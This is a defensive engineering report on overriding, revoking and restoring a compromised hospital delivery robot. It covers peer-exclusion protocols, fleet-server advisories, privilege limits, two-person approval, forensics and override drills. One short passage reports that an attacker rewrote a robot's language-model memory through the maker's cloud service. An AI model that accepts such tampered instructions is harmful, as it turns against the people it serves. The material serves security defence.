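Both methods work only if the target avoids collisions, which a robot with a reprogrammed safety controller may not do. A ring of moving robots could also trap a patient in a corridor. Hemming in is more promising for drones in open air than for hospital robots.

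### A blocklist built from accusations

Robots can also decide among themselves whose messages to ignore. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do this without a central server. A "Byzantine" robot is one that is faulty or hostile.

Any robot with an identity from the fleet's authority may accuse any other by signing a message that names it. Honest robots accuse only when they observe something impossible, such as another robot reporting a target in a place where they can see there is none. Hostile robots may accuse whomever they like. Every honest robot forwards the accusations it receives, and then:

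1. draws a line between the accuser and the accused for each accusation
2. selects as many lines as possible without using any robot twice
3. blocks both robots on each selected line

The method assumes that honest robots never make false accusations, so at least one robot on every line must be hostile, although nobody can tell which.

Suppose robots 3, 5 and 8 accuse robot 17, and robot 17 accuses robots 9, 10 and 11. All six accusations involve robot 17, so the others can select only one. They block the two robots in that accusation, which are robot 17 and one honest robot, however many robots robot 17 accuses. The blocked honest robot can keep working and forwarding messages, but the others ignore its own observations.

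The method has no fixed limit on hostile robots, but two conditions must hold for it to block them all:

- Each hostile robot must have a different honest robot to pair with, so hostile robots can't outnumber honest ones.
- Accusations must still reach every honest robot if the hostile ones refuse to forward them. In a fixed network with F hostile robots, each robot therefore needs direct links to at least F + 1 others.

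If an intruder controlled 14 of the hospital's 40 robots, each robot would need 15 links, compared with 29 under W-MSR, an older method that discards the most extreme values a robot receives. But the blocklist would also contain 14 honest robots, so only 12 robots would still be trusted. Revoking the 14 hostile robots centrally would leave all 26 honest robots trusted.

Wardega and colleagues simulated three tasks:

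| Task | Honest robots | Hostile robots | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a target | 200 | 100 | False sightings | All hostile robots blocked by about step 400, then almost no error |
| Setting clocks | 100 | 45 | Times 1,000 steps ahead | All blocked by about step 400, then normal accuracy |
| Working out positions | 120 | 50 | Positions up to 20 metres off along each axis | Errors near 20 metres at first, then normal accuracy |

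These are large numbers of attackers. W-MSR did much worse than the blocklist on the first two tasks. In the first task, when W-MSR was set to tolerate all 100 hostile robots, news of the target's movements couldn't spread. The blocklist, however, lets attacks succeed until enough accusations have arrived.

The main weakness is the assumption that honest robots never accuse others wrongly. The hospital's detector raises 0.8 false alarms a day. If each one led an honest robot to accuse another honest robot, and accusations never expired, the fleet could block up to 16 honest robots in ten days. Wardega and colleagues leave mistaken accusations to future work.

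### Making false reports expensive

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, limit how often a hostile robot can report. Their robots share a blockchain, a record in which each block of entries contains a hash of the previous block, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. Every robot keeps a copy of the blockchain and runs the same program, called a smart contract, on it.

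The robots had to estimate how much of a floor was white. Sending an estimate costs 40 tokens. After an initial round, the contract rejects estimates more than 20 percentage points from the current average. Robots whose estimates are accepted get their 40 tokens back and split the tokens from rejected estimates equally. With 16 robots and three rejections, each of the other 13 gains 120 ÷ 13, or about 9.2 tokens.

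Each robot also receives a basic income of 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By block 1,024, this adds up to 220 tokens. Blocks are at least 15 seconds apart, so reaching that block takes more than four hours. If the contract rejected all of a robot's estimates, the robot could have sent only five in that time.

In tests with 24 physical robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points even when nine were hostile. The method also worked with 120 simulated robots, a quarter of them hostile. However, two honest robots that sent poor estimates early in one run earned far fewer tokens afterwards.

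Hostile robots can exploit token rewards. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) tested hostile robots that began by sending good data. When there were three or more, they earned more tokens than the honest robots and could take control of the shared result. A robot that runs out of tokens can no longer send data, but it can still drive into someone.

### Voting robots out

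A successor, *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, November 2026), lets robots join during operation and vote others out. Each robot submits a list of suspects. After a wait of five blocks, the smart contract removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. Each robot keeps its reasons for suspicion private, so a hostile robot can't study a published threshold and stay just inside it.

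Voting is slow for a hospital. Robots check for suspects about every eight minutes, or when the contract prompts them, and five blocks add at least 75 seconds. Without a prompt, a robot that turned hostile at a random moment would stay in the swarm for more than five minutes on average.

New robots must contribute a set number of valid estimates before they can vote. In one simulation, 12 honest robots faced hostile newcomers, and two more arrived for each robot voted out. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates to vote, hostile robots made up as much as 80 percent of the swarm, but their share fell below a third after new ones stopped arriving. When newcomers needed only one, the hostile robots voted out all the honest ones and made up the whole swarm. Removing honest robots could also stall the blockchain, preventing further votes.

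Even the longer probation led to wrongful removals, especially when hostile robots reported values close to the average. The physical demonstration used eight robots and tested each of four settings once, so it mainly shows that the system can run on real hardware.

### Central revocation or exclusion by peers

| | Central revocation | Exclusion by peers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds after a decision, if messages get through | As fast as accusations spread, or several minutes for a vote |
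| False exclusion | One mistaken or stolen command can exclude many sound robots | Hostile robots can get sound ones blocked or voted out |
| Lost connection | Controllers may trust the robot until its credentials expire | Nearby robots can still act, but separate groups may disagree |
| Accountability | A named operator made the decision | Signed records show who accused or voted, but no one person is responsible |

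Central revocation works best in a building with one owner and a reliable network. The operator can check lift logs and cameras that the robots can't access, and can exclude robot 17 without also losing an uncompromised one.

Peer exclusion makes most sense for drones searching a disaster area beyond radio range, where they might never act if they had to wait for an operator. It also suits robots from several owners who don't accept a common authority. A blockchain adds a good record because investigators can recover the whole log from any one robot, as Strobel and colleagues point out. If the voting rules are private, though, the log would show which robots voted against robot 17 but not why.

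Zakir and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a compromise in which people set the voting rules and can pause or review a removal. A hospital could go further and let its robots impose only a temporary block. If two robots accused robot 17, the rest would ignore that robot's messages until the operator decided.

### Robot 17 approaches the lift

Suppose robot 17 has ignored a stop command and is 30 metres from lift B on the third floor, moving at 1.5 m/s. It will arrive in 20 seconds, which is too little time for an operator to give six separate commands. One containment button should therefore start all of these steps:

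1. **Lift:** Within five seconds, lift B's controller has the new revocation list and refuses robot 17. The lift skips the third floor and takes its passengers to another one, while lift A stays in service for people on other floors.
2. **Corridor door:** A door 20 metres ahead of the robot starts to close, unless its sensor detects a person. The robot would reach it in about 13 seconds. Anyone on the robot's side must still be able to open it by hand.
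3. **Other robots:** They discard robot 17's messages, and the fleet manager closes the routes around it. In an Open-RMF forum thread, *How to inform RMF that lift or door are not available?*, cwrx777 sketches software that would close such routes automatically when a lift becomes unavailable.
4. **Network:** The access points block robot 17. If the intruder was steering it over the hospital's Wi-Fi, the robot loses its driver, but it may keep moving.
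5. **Lift doors:** If the corridor door didn't close in time, robot 17 reaches lift B after 20 seconds and finds its doors shut. With a working scanner it stops. Without one it may hit the doors at full speed, so an announcement must already have cleared the people waiting there. The hospital should ask the lift's maker beforehand whether the doors can withstand a loaded robot.
6. **Staff:** Two people approach from behind and press the stop button. If the wheels keep turning, they disconnect the battery.
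7. **Chargers:** If nobody can reach the robot safely, staff keep people away until its battery runs out. The chargers stay off so that it can't start again.

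## Protecting the power to override

An intruder who controlled the server behind the containment button could close doors, redirect lifts and send orders to all 40 robots. The central system therefore needs better protection than any single robot. The hospital also needs to limit what the system can do if someone takes it over.

### Weak access control at the centre

In 2022, the fleet server for Aethon's TUG hospital robots had flaws that let someone take control of the robots without logging in, according to *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. An intruder could also add administrators and change or delete existing accounts, and so might have locked out the staff who would normally stop the robots. Other flaws exposed hashed passwords and affected the web pages that staff used to manage the fleet.

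Aethon fixed the flaws with version 24 of its software. It also checked that every site had an active firewall and the new version installed. CISA knew of no public attack tools aimed at these flaws.

The maker's cloud can also be the weak point. In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, tried to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the credentials for his own vacuum also gave him access to nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries, including their cameras, microphones and maps. As with the Shark vacuums, the cloud service had checked who was connecting but not which devices that person owned. DroneXL (2026) points out that DJI's encryption didn't prevent this, because it protected messages on their way to the server but not from other users the server had let in.

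DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* states that the company itself found the fault in late January, has fully fixed it and has no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. DJI installed two fixes on its own servers, on 8 and 10 February, so owners didn't have to act. But DroneXL reports that the first fix had not reached every server, and thousands of vacuums were still exposed after DJI had said the problem was fixed. At least one other flaw was still unfixed on 17 February. A hospital whose supplier announces a fix should test it, for example by checking whether an account for one robot can still read another robot's messages.

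Pudu makes robots that work in public buildings. In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, bobdahacker describes finding in August 2025 that the company's management service let any user with a valid login send any Pudu robot anywhere.

An intruder may also be able to change how a robot's language model behaves. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that Azdoufal used the maker's service to rewrite the memory of a reporter's toy robot, with the reporter's cooperation. He said an attacker could do this to the whole fleet at once. If a hospital's robots plan with a language model, the model's instructions need as much protection as driving commands.

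The robot-dog flaws that Modern Robotics reported in December 2026 were in the robot's own controls, not in a fleet server. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published in July by Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, explains that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, watch the cameras, steer the robot and operate its emergency stop. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

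INCIBE listed no fix, nor did it list one in its October 2025 advisory on an earlier version, which let an attacker impersonate the control tablet. Slow repairs seem to be common with robots. Modern Robotics cites a new public database in which only 127 of 255 robot-specific flaws had confirmed evidence of a fix, so a hospital should expect to run its fleet with some known flaws unfixed.

### Misusing a legitimate command

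An intruder may need only the commands that administrators already have. On 11 March 2026 attackers disrupted Stryker, a medical technology company. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that they probably got into the console Stryker used to manage its devices. They then reportedly used the console's built-in remote wipe to reset the devices. The devices weren't robots, but someone could misuse a fleet manager's stop command in the same way.

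An accident in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March shows what a mass stop could do. At least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in the road, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), and local media said some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that some cars stopped on an expressway and that there were minor collisions but no injuries. China later suspended new licences for driverless cars, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. The police blamed a system failure, but an intruder with a working stop command could have deliberately caused the same disruption.

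### Easy to restrict, hard to permit

*Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that makes a stolen robot less useful to an intruder. The operator must sign any increase in a robot's privileges, but lowering them doesn't require the operator. "Caste" is the paper's word for a role and the actions it allows.

The operator ranks the roles before the fleet starts work. If role c ranks no higher than role c′, written c ⪯ c′, then:

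actions(c) ⊆ actions(c′)

This means that the higher role includes everything the lower one may do. Some pairs of roles have no ranking. For example, a cleaning robot may enter private rooms but carry nothing, while a linen robot may carry loads but not enter those rooms. Each robot can work out for itself which of these rules applies to a proposed change:

| Change of role | Hospital example | Who must agree |
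|---|---|---|
| To a role with strictly fewer actions | From delivering linen to waiting at a charger | A quorum of the robots |
| To a role with more privileges, within preset limits | From light loads to heavier ones | The operator, who may approve an allowance in advance |
| Any other change, and any move into a role that the operator has reserved | Starting to deliver medicines | The operator, case by case |

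The preset limits apply separately to each measure of privilege, or axis, such as payload or battery use. For an axis α, the rule is:

Δ_α(c\*, c′) ≤ B_α

Here c\* is the baseline role that the operator last signed, c′ is the proposed role, Δ_α is the increase between them on that axis, and B_α is the largest increase allowed. Suppose robot 17's baseline role lets it carry 20 kg, and the largest increase allowed is 10 kg. It can then move to a role that lets it carry at most 30 kg. If the rule measured each increase from the robot's current role, an intruder could raise the load from 20 kg to 30 kg, then to 40 kg. Dropping to a 5 kg role first doesn't change the 30 kg limit, because the baseline stays at 20 kg.

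Every role change goes into an audit log. An entry records the old and new roles, the time, the robot's identity and the observation that prompted the change, such as a low battery. The sensor signs the observation, the robot signs the request, and the operator signs too if the change needs approval. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, as in a blockchain. The operator periodically signs a hash that covers a batch of entries, so an auditor can check the log without being connected to the fleet.

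### What a quorum of 27 can and can't do

A robot that wants to lower its own privileges needs signed acknowledgements from enough of the fleet. With N robots, the protocol tolerates f hostile ones and needs a quorum of q:

- f = (N − 1) ÷ 3, rounded down = 39 ÷ 3 = 13
- q = (N + f + 1) ÷ 2, rounded up = 54 ÷ 2 = 27

Any two groups of 27 robots out of 40 share at least 14 members. At most 13 robots are hostile, so at least one of the 14 is honest. An honest robot signs only one entry for each position in the log, which prevents the fleet from accepting two conflicting versions.

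If 13 hostile robots refuse to answer, the change needs answers from all 27 honest ones, so a single honest robot in a basement with no signal would block it. With 14 hostile robots, only 26 honest ones remain, so the hostile group could block every voluntary reduction. It could also get two conflicting entries accepted by persuading a different 13 honest robots to sign each.

Qin and colleagues tested the protocol with real signatures on simulated networks of 10, 50 and 100 robots. Lowering a robot's privileges took a median of 6.0, 11.3 and 17.7 milliseconds, compared with 2.1, 3.4 and 4.8 without the checks. These delays are negligible for a delivery robot.

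The researchers also tried four kinds of attack 7,500 times each:

- lowering a robot's privileges and then raising them again to gain extra room
- making repeated small increases
- forging the operator's signature
- inventing the observation behind a change

None of the attempted attacks succeeded, as the design guarantees if the software follows it. A simpler version that required only a valid operator's signature stopped the forged signatures but let through every attempt at the other three attacks. An operator's signature is therefore not enough if the operator may sign requests without seeing their combined effect.

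About 70 percent of requests for more privileges fell within an allowance the operator had approved in advance. The rest needed a live signature, which the simulation assumed would take a median of 85 milliseconds. That delay is reasonable for a distant computer, but a person who reads the request might take 20 seconds. The advance allowance is convenient but could help an intruder on robot 17, so the operator should cancel any unused part when revoking the robot's permissions.

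Qin and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the protocol. The software accepts replayed requests and out-of-date sensor readings. A compromised sensor with a valid key can sign false observations, and someone who steals the operator's key can approve any increase. The researchers haven't tested the protocol on physical robots, and it can't stop a compromised robot from using its own motors.

The main difficulty after a compromise is that each robot has to propose any cut to its own privileges. An uncompromised robot with a low battery will do this, but an intruder on robot 17 has no reason to. The hospital would have to let the operator or fleet manager lower any robot's privileges, and that power would give an attacker a new target.

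### When the restriction is the attack

Qin and colleagues prove that no series of reductions can give a robot an action it didn't have at the start. This is a good argument for making reductions easy, but a robot with fewer permitted actions isn't necessarily safer. The Wuhan cars lost only the ability to move, which left passengers stranded in traffic. If anyone who reaches the fleet manager can restrict all 40 robots, an intruder could halt every delivery of blood samples without gaining any new permissions.

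A rate limit slows such an attack. If the fleet accepts at most three remote stops every ten minutes, an intruder needs 130 minutes to halt 40 robots, which should give staff time to notice. The limit has to apply to the whole fleet, not each account, because an intruder who can create accounts, as was possible on the Aethon server, could stop three more robots with each new one. A separate device should count the stops, since an intruder could reset a counter on the fleet manager.

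To make false stops harder to fabricate, an automatic stop would have to include a recent signed reading from a sensor or door controller, with a number that can be used only once. This would also close the replay gap in Qin and colleagues' software. A compromised sensor could still sign false readings, so stopping many robots should require readings from several independent sources. When a person orders a stop, their signature and a short reason should be enough.

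A cap limits how many robots can be stopped remotely at once, for example to ten. But an intruder could reach the cap by stopping ten uncompromised robots, leaving the operator unable to stop a compromised one. A second person should be able to approve stops beyond the cap. Stops by a safety controller or an emergency stop button should never count towards the cap.

The hospital could also allow local appeals. A trained staff member who finds a stopped robot could inspect it and use a physical key to let it finish an urgent delivery at walking pace. The key should restore only basic movement, and only for a few minutes. Staff shouldn't be able to release a robot that the operator has individually marked as compromised, because an intruder could phone the ward and ask a nurse to do it.

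These measures can limit a mass stop but not rule it out. The hospital should still make it easier to stop a robot than to authorise one, because staff can restart a wrongly stopped robot but may never recover drugs that a wrongly authorised one has carried away. For cars and drones, the easier action should be to bring the vehicle to a safe state, not simply to stop it.

### Keys that can stay offline

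The asymmetry between stopping a robot and granting it new permissions also determines which signing keys must be online. The operator may need to stop a robot at any moment, so the key that signs stop commands must be online. New permissions are rarely so urgent, so the key that signs them can usually stay offline.

| What the key can authorise | Where to keep it | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
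| Stops and withdrawals | Online, on a small server separate from the fleet manager | Halt robots, up to the rate limit and the cap |
| Routine missions | Online, in the task software | Send robots on missions within their existing limits |
| New permissions and higher limits | Offline | Give robots more privileges |
| New identities | Offline, apart from the permissions key | Add false robots to the fleet |

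To use an offline key, staff carry the proposed change to a computer with no network connection, sign it there and carry the result back. This keeps the key away from an intruder on the fleet manager, but the intruder could still alter the proposal before anyone signs it. The signing computer should display the change in plain words, such as "robot 17 may open the pharmacy hatch until 18:00". Staff should compare this description with the original written request, not with the fleet manager's screen.

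The hospital must also be able to revoke the fleet manager's certificate. The key that signs the revocation list therefore can't be stored only on the fleet manager, and the robots have to check the list before they accept orders. A robot that rejects the fleet manager will soon have no route to follow, so the separate stop server should be able to bring all 40 robots to a safe state while staff start a clean replacement fleet manager.

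### Approval by two people

After the Stryker attack, CISA (2026) advised organisations to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping devices, and for changes to scripts, settings and administrators' roles. If role changes did not need this approval, an intruder who could make them might remove the approval rule and then wipe the devices alone.

Suppose a hospital has five administrators, and each has a 2 percent chance of losing control of their account in a year. If these events are independent:

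- chance that an intruder gets at least one account = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent
- chance that an intruder gets at least two = 1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.4 percent

Requiring two approvals makes the risk about 25 times smaller. The benefit is smaller if one deceptive email could fool several administrators, and it disappears if an intruder can create accounts on the server that counts the approvals. Each approver should therefore sign with a key in a separate device, such as a smart card. The robots should store the matching public keys and check both signatures themselves.

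Requiring a second approval can also delay an urgent action. If two people are on duty and each answers within a minute 90 percent of the time, both answer in time only 81 percent of the time. If three people are on duty and any two can approve, at least two answer in time about 97 percent of the time.

Requiring two approvals makes sense for halting the entire fleet remotely, exceeding the cap, raising limits or installing new software, but not for stopping one robot or one floor. During a fire or an obvious attack, staff should be able to use the wall buttons without approval.

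### Limits that the robot enforces

A robot can protect people from a compromised fleet manager by rejecting dangerous orders. Robot 17's safety controller could store a maximum speed and a map of forbidden areas, both signed with the offline key. If an intruder on the fleet manager ordered the robot to drive down a staircase at top speed, the safety controller would cut the power before the robot reached the stairs.

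| Command from the fleet manager | What the robot should check |
|---|---|
| Stop | The signature, and that the command is new |
| Resume | That no emergency stop is in force and no one has marked the robot as compromised |
| Drive a new route | That the route stays within its signed area and speed limit |
| Raise a limit | Two approvals and a signature from the offline key |
| Install software | Signatures from both the maker and the hospital |
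| Change the safety program | That someone is physically present with a key |

These checks should never prevent the robot from obeying a valid stop command, although its safety controller may first move it clear of a doorway. An intruder who controls robot 17's main computer can skip any check that runs there. The hospital therefore needs the lift and door controllers to enforce limits in case someone takes over a robot, in addition to the limits the robots enforce in case someone takes over the fleet manager.

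Checking each order separately can also miss an attack made up of many permitted orders. An intruder could send all 40 robots to the same corridor, each by an allowed route at a safe speed, and block the way to the operating theatres. Limiting how many robots may be in each corridor at once would prevent this, if something other than the fleet manager counts them. Where a corridor has powered doors, their controllers could count the robots and keep the doors closed to a fourth until one of the first three has left.

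## Returning robots to service and testing the override

Once robot 17 has been stopped and its credentials revoked, the hospital is one robot short and staff will want it back. Wiping it and reinstating its old certificate would be quickest, but wiping it would destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in, and reinstating the certificate would make any copy the intruder made of the old key work again.

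### Copying the evidence first

The contents of robot 17's memory disappear when its computer loses power, and they may include the only trace of an attack that never changed a stored file. If the robot is safe to approach, staff should cut the motor power and disconnect it from the network, but leave the computer running. A technician can then copy the memory before the storage. If disconnecting the battery is the only way to stop the robot, staff should do so, even though they will lose any evidence in its memory.

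*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends preserving the integrity and provenance of incident data. For robot 17, the technician could compute a hash of each copy, store the hash elsewhere and record who has handled the copy. Staff should also save the logs of the message broker, the lift and door controllers and the Wi-Fi access points before new entries overwrite them. Those logs are better evidence than robot 17's own, which the intruder could have edited.

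Some organisations let an attacker carry on in an isolated system to learn more about the attack. NIST warns that this delay can be dangerous. A hospital shouldn't try it with a robot that can still move.

### Finding how the intruder got in

Investigators then put the events in order. Suppose a technician's laptop connected to robot 17 at 1:55 am, and the robot made its first odd request at 2:10. The laptop is a likely entry point, so it and every robot it has been used to service may be compromised.

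NIST advises checking other potential targets besides the known ones, because an attack could otherwise continue on them indefinitely. The hospital should start with robots that share robot 17's software, AI model or supplier account. Checking a sample isn't enough. If the intruder also controls four of the other 39 robots, a random sample of ten has only a 71 percent chance of including any of them. A quicker approach is to search all 39 for the specific traces found on robot 17, such as an altered file or an unfamiliar network address, and fully examine any that match.

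### Reinstalling the software

The technician should reinstall robot 17's software from an image (a complete copy) signed by the maker, after checking the signature. A recent backup is riskier because, if the intruder arrived three weeks ago, every nightly backup since then may contain the intruder's program. Maps and settings may have to come from a backup, so someone should compare them with the approved versions.

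Reinstalling the main computer's software may leave the safety controller unchanged. *CAI* (2025), which describes an AI tool for security testing, reports evidence that an attacker had disabled the protective stop zones on a MiR-100 transport robot. Such a robot might make deliveries normally but fail to stop when someone steps in front of it.

A technician can detect such changes by comparing checksums, which are short values computed from the safety settings. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) says that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers this kind of check. A matching checksum doesn't prove that the scanner or the brakes work, so the technician should also put a test obstacle in the robot's path and press the stop button while the robot is moving.

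Before the robot returns to work, the hospital has to fix the weakness that let the intruder in, or the intruder can use it again. NIST says the hardware may also need replacing if the attacker is highly sophisticated and investigators don't know the full extent of the attack. For most hospitals, that would mean sending the robot back to its maker.

Robot 17 should then pass remote attestation and generate a new key pair inside its security chip. The hospital issues a certificate for the new key under a new name, such as "robot 17b", so that old permission files no longer match. The old certificate stays revoked. Staff also need to change any Wi-Fi passwords and login details that were stored on the robot.

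### Suspension and permanent revocation

A suspension blocks a credential until the operator lifts it, which suits an alarm that nobody has checked yet. Permanent revocation is the right choice if an intruder may have copied the key, because lifting a suspension would make the copy valid again.

Suspending robots that fail an inspection, instead of revoking them, could save the example hospital about $100,000 over two years. In the earlier calculation, about 29 uncompromised robots failed an inspection in that time, and revoking each one cost $5,000. The saving assumes that a closer inspection would clear each of them for $1,500. Controllers would have to reject suspended credentials as strictly as revoked ones. The X.509 certificate standard supports suspension through an entry called a certificate hold, but the hospital should test how its controllers handle one.

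Under RCAN's *Robot Identity Revocation*, part of a draft specification for communication between robots, an owner can lift a suspension, but revoking a robot's identity is irreversible. RCAN handles keys separately from identities, so an owner could suspend robot 17, replace its key and then lift the suspension.

RCAN also requires other robots to keep accepting emergency stops from a revoked robot, while rejecting its commands to resume. This could protect people if the robot detects a real danger, but an intruder could use it to halt the fleet. The hospital would need to apply its limit on remote stops to these messages too.

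### Restoring permissions in stages

Even a reinstalled robot may still be compromised, so it should get its permissions back gradually. The times below are illustrative.

| Stage | What the robot may do | Shortest time | Before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test room | Drive without cargo or access to lifts and doors | 2 hours | It stops for obstacles and at the stop button |
| Accompanied | Carry linen at 0.5 m/s with a staff member beside it | 1 day | Its reports match the lift and door logs |
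| Routine work | Carry linen alone | 1 week | Staff can explain every refused request |
| Full work | Use the pharmacy hatch with a mission token | No limit | Not applicable |

The permissions for the first three stages should expire automatically, so that robot 17b loses its access if nobody approves the next stage.

Observation works best against an intruder who acts often. If a hidden program does something noticeable once every 100 working hours on average, the chance that it will do nothing noticeable is 82 percent over a 20-hour day and 25 percent over a week of such days, so a week without warning signs can't make up for a poor reinstallation.

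Further testing also costs work. At $50 for ten minutes, keeping the robot out of service for a 20-hour day costs $6,000. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the intruder survived the reinstallation, a day of tests would detect 90 percent of such cases, and a missed intruder could do $500,000 of harm. Then:

- expected saving from the first day = 0.05 × 0.9 × $500,000 = $22,500
- chance of compromise if the robot passes = 0.005 ÷ 0.955 ≈ 0.5 percent
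- expected saving from a second, equally good day ≈ $2,400

The first day of testing is clearly worth $6,000, but the second isn't, even if its tests are independent of the first day's. Repeating the same tests would probably miss the same intruder and save even less.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, a broad category that includes hardware and software connected to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. TechTarget notes that severe incidents include running malicious code in a product. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary gives these deadlines:

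| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | Within a month |

If the maker first learns of the attack from the hospital's call at 9 am on Monday, the early warning is due by 9 am on Tuesday and the full notification by 9 am on Thursday. The maker submits both through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

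These deadlines apply to reports, not repairs. If a fix took 141 days, as it did for the Shark vacuums, the final report on an exploited vulnerability might not be due until day 155. The hospital's purchase contract should therefore set separate deadlines for warning the hospital and for supplying a fix or workaround. Hospitals may have reporting duties of their own under other laws.

Most of the Act's other obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* briefing.

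### ISO 10218 and IEC 62443

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 had no cybersecurity requirements, but Hartmann and colleagues explain that the 2025 edition requires robot makers to assess cyber threats. If a threat could create a security risk, makers must take measures that include user authentication, secure communication interfaces and encryption. The instructions must describe the robot's protections against unauthorised access and the organisational measures users need to take. The standard's second part, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, has cybersecurity clauses for companies that install robots.

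The standard is a poor fit for the example hospital. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public, and doesn't cover hazards from the movement of mobile platforms. A factory with robot arms could use it directly, but a hospital could at most use its security clauses in a contract.

In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a member of the committee that revised the standard welcomes its security clauses but says they contain limited information. The standard refers to the technical specification IEC TS 63074, which defers to IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems.

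IEC 62443 is more useful to a hospital because it applies to the whole control system. Its part 3-3 grades requirements by four security levels, and three of them bear directly on overriding and revoking robots:

- Authentication must not hinder emergency actions, so a nurse shouldn't have to log in to stop a robot.
- Every device needs a unique identity only from level 3. At level 2, robots could still share credentials.
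- Two people's approval for actions with serious effects becomes a requirement only at level 4.

A contract that asks only for "IEC 62443 compliance" could therefore leave out the individual identities that revocation depends on. The buyer should specify the security level or list the requirements it needs.

The series also requires recovery to a known secure state. skynarciss, a blog discussing the equivalent rule for ships, points out that a system can be running again without being secure. A successful linen delivery by robot 17b shows that the robot runs, but not that its stop zones are active.

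### Measuring each delay separately

An assessor can judge an override by simulating a compromise and recording when the simulation starts, when the alarm sounds, when a person or system commits to act, when the command arrives, and when it takes effect. The intervals between these events are, in order, the detection, decision, delivery and enforcement times.

The total time of a revocation drill can hide a fault in one of its stages. Suppose two drills each take 150 seconds. In the first, detection takes 115 seconds and enforcement takes two. In the second, someone notices the problem after seven seconds, but the door keeps accepting robot 17's requests for 110 seconds after the revocation arrives. The second system would do much worse on a night when nobody noticed the problem so quickly.

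The measurements need a common clock. If a lift controller's clock is three seconds slow, a command that takes one second to arrive will seem to arrive two seconds before it was sent. A test computer can time a revocation by sending a harmless request every second with the robot's old credentials and recording the last one that a controller accepts. A camera is better than the robot's own report for timing a stop.

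Operators respond faster when they expect a drill, so some drills should be unannounced. A duty manager should know about each of these and be able to call it off. Drills that involve people can't be run often, and ten successes in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. Software can test delivery and enforcement every night on a spare robot. About 300 successes in a row would lower that upper limit to 1 percent, as long as conditions stayed the same.

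### Drills under difficult conditions

The drills should cover at least four situations that a test under normal conditions would miss.

The assessor disconnects a moving robot from the network and times how long it takes to stop after the heartbeats cease. In a separate test, the assessor disconnects the pharmacy hatch's controller just before the robot's permissions are revoked. The hatch should refuse the robot once the controller's stored permission expires.

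**If the central server is down**, the operator should still be able to stop a robot through the separate stop server, and the other 39 should keep working for as long as their credentials allow. A fleet that follows RCAN's default settings needs particular care. Its robots rely on stored revocation data for up to an hour, then accept commands only from the same owner and the same network. An intruder on robot 17 could meet both conditions.

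One test covers revocation during an open session. The test robot connects to a door controller before the operator revokes its certificate, then keeps sending requests over the same connection. RTI's small example for its Connext software removes a program from a running system and later readmits it, so a technician could use it to practise both steps before trying them on a robot.

**The robot doesn't comply.** The test robot runs software that discards every order to stop. Its safety controller should still stop it. In a second test, the assessor also disconnects the stop receiver to check whether the doors and lifts can contain the robot. The second test needs an empty corridor, a low speed and a person with an independent way to cut the motor power.

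A good fifth drill would test the response to a harmless fault. The assessor could switch off one access point and count how many uncompromised robots the fleet manager suspends. An arrangement that halts half the fleet over a network fault is a bad one, even if it passes every attack drill.

### Sample results for the hospital

The limits and results below are invented, but most of the limits follow from settings chosen earlier. For example, controllers poll for revocations every 5 seconds, so each revocation should reach them within about 6 seconds.

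| Drill | What the assessor measures | Limit | Result | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | Detection | 120 s | 70 s | Door logs don't reach the detector |
| Normal conditions | Decision to revoke | 30 s | 85 s (fail) | No written rule, or an overloaded operator |
| Normal conditions | Delivery of the revocation to all 20 controllers | 6 s | 5 s | One controller isn't polling |
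| Robot's link cut | Time from the last heartbeat until the robot stands still | 3.5 s | 3.3 s | A standby server is still sending heartbeats |
| Hatch's link cut | Time until the hatch refuses the robot | 10 s | 600 s (fail) | The hatch has the linen store's expiry setting |
| Server down | Delivery and enforcement of a stop | 3 s | 2.5 s | The stop server depends on the fleet manager |
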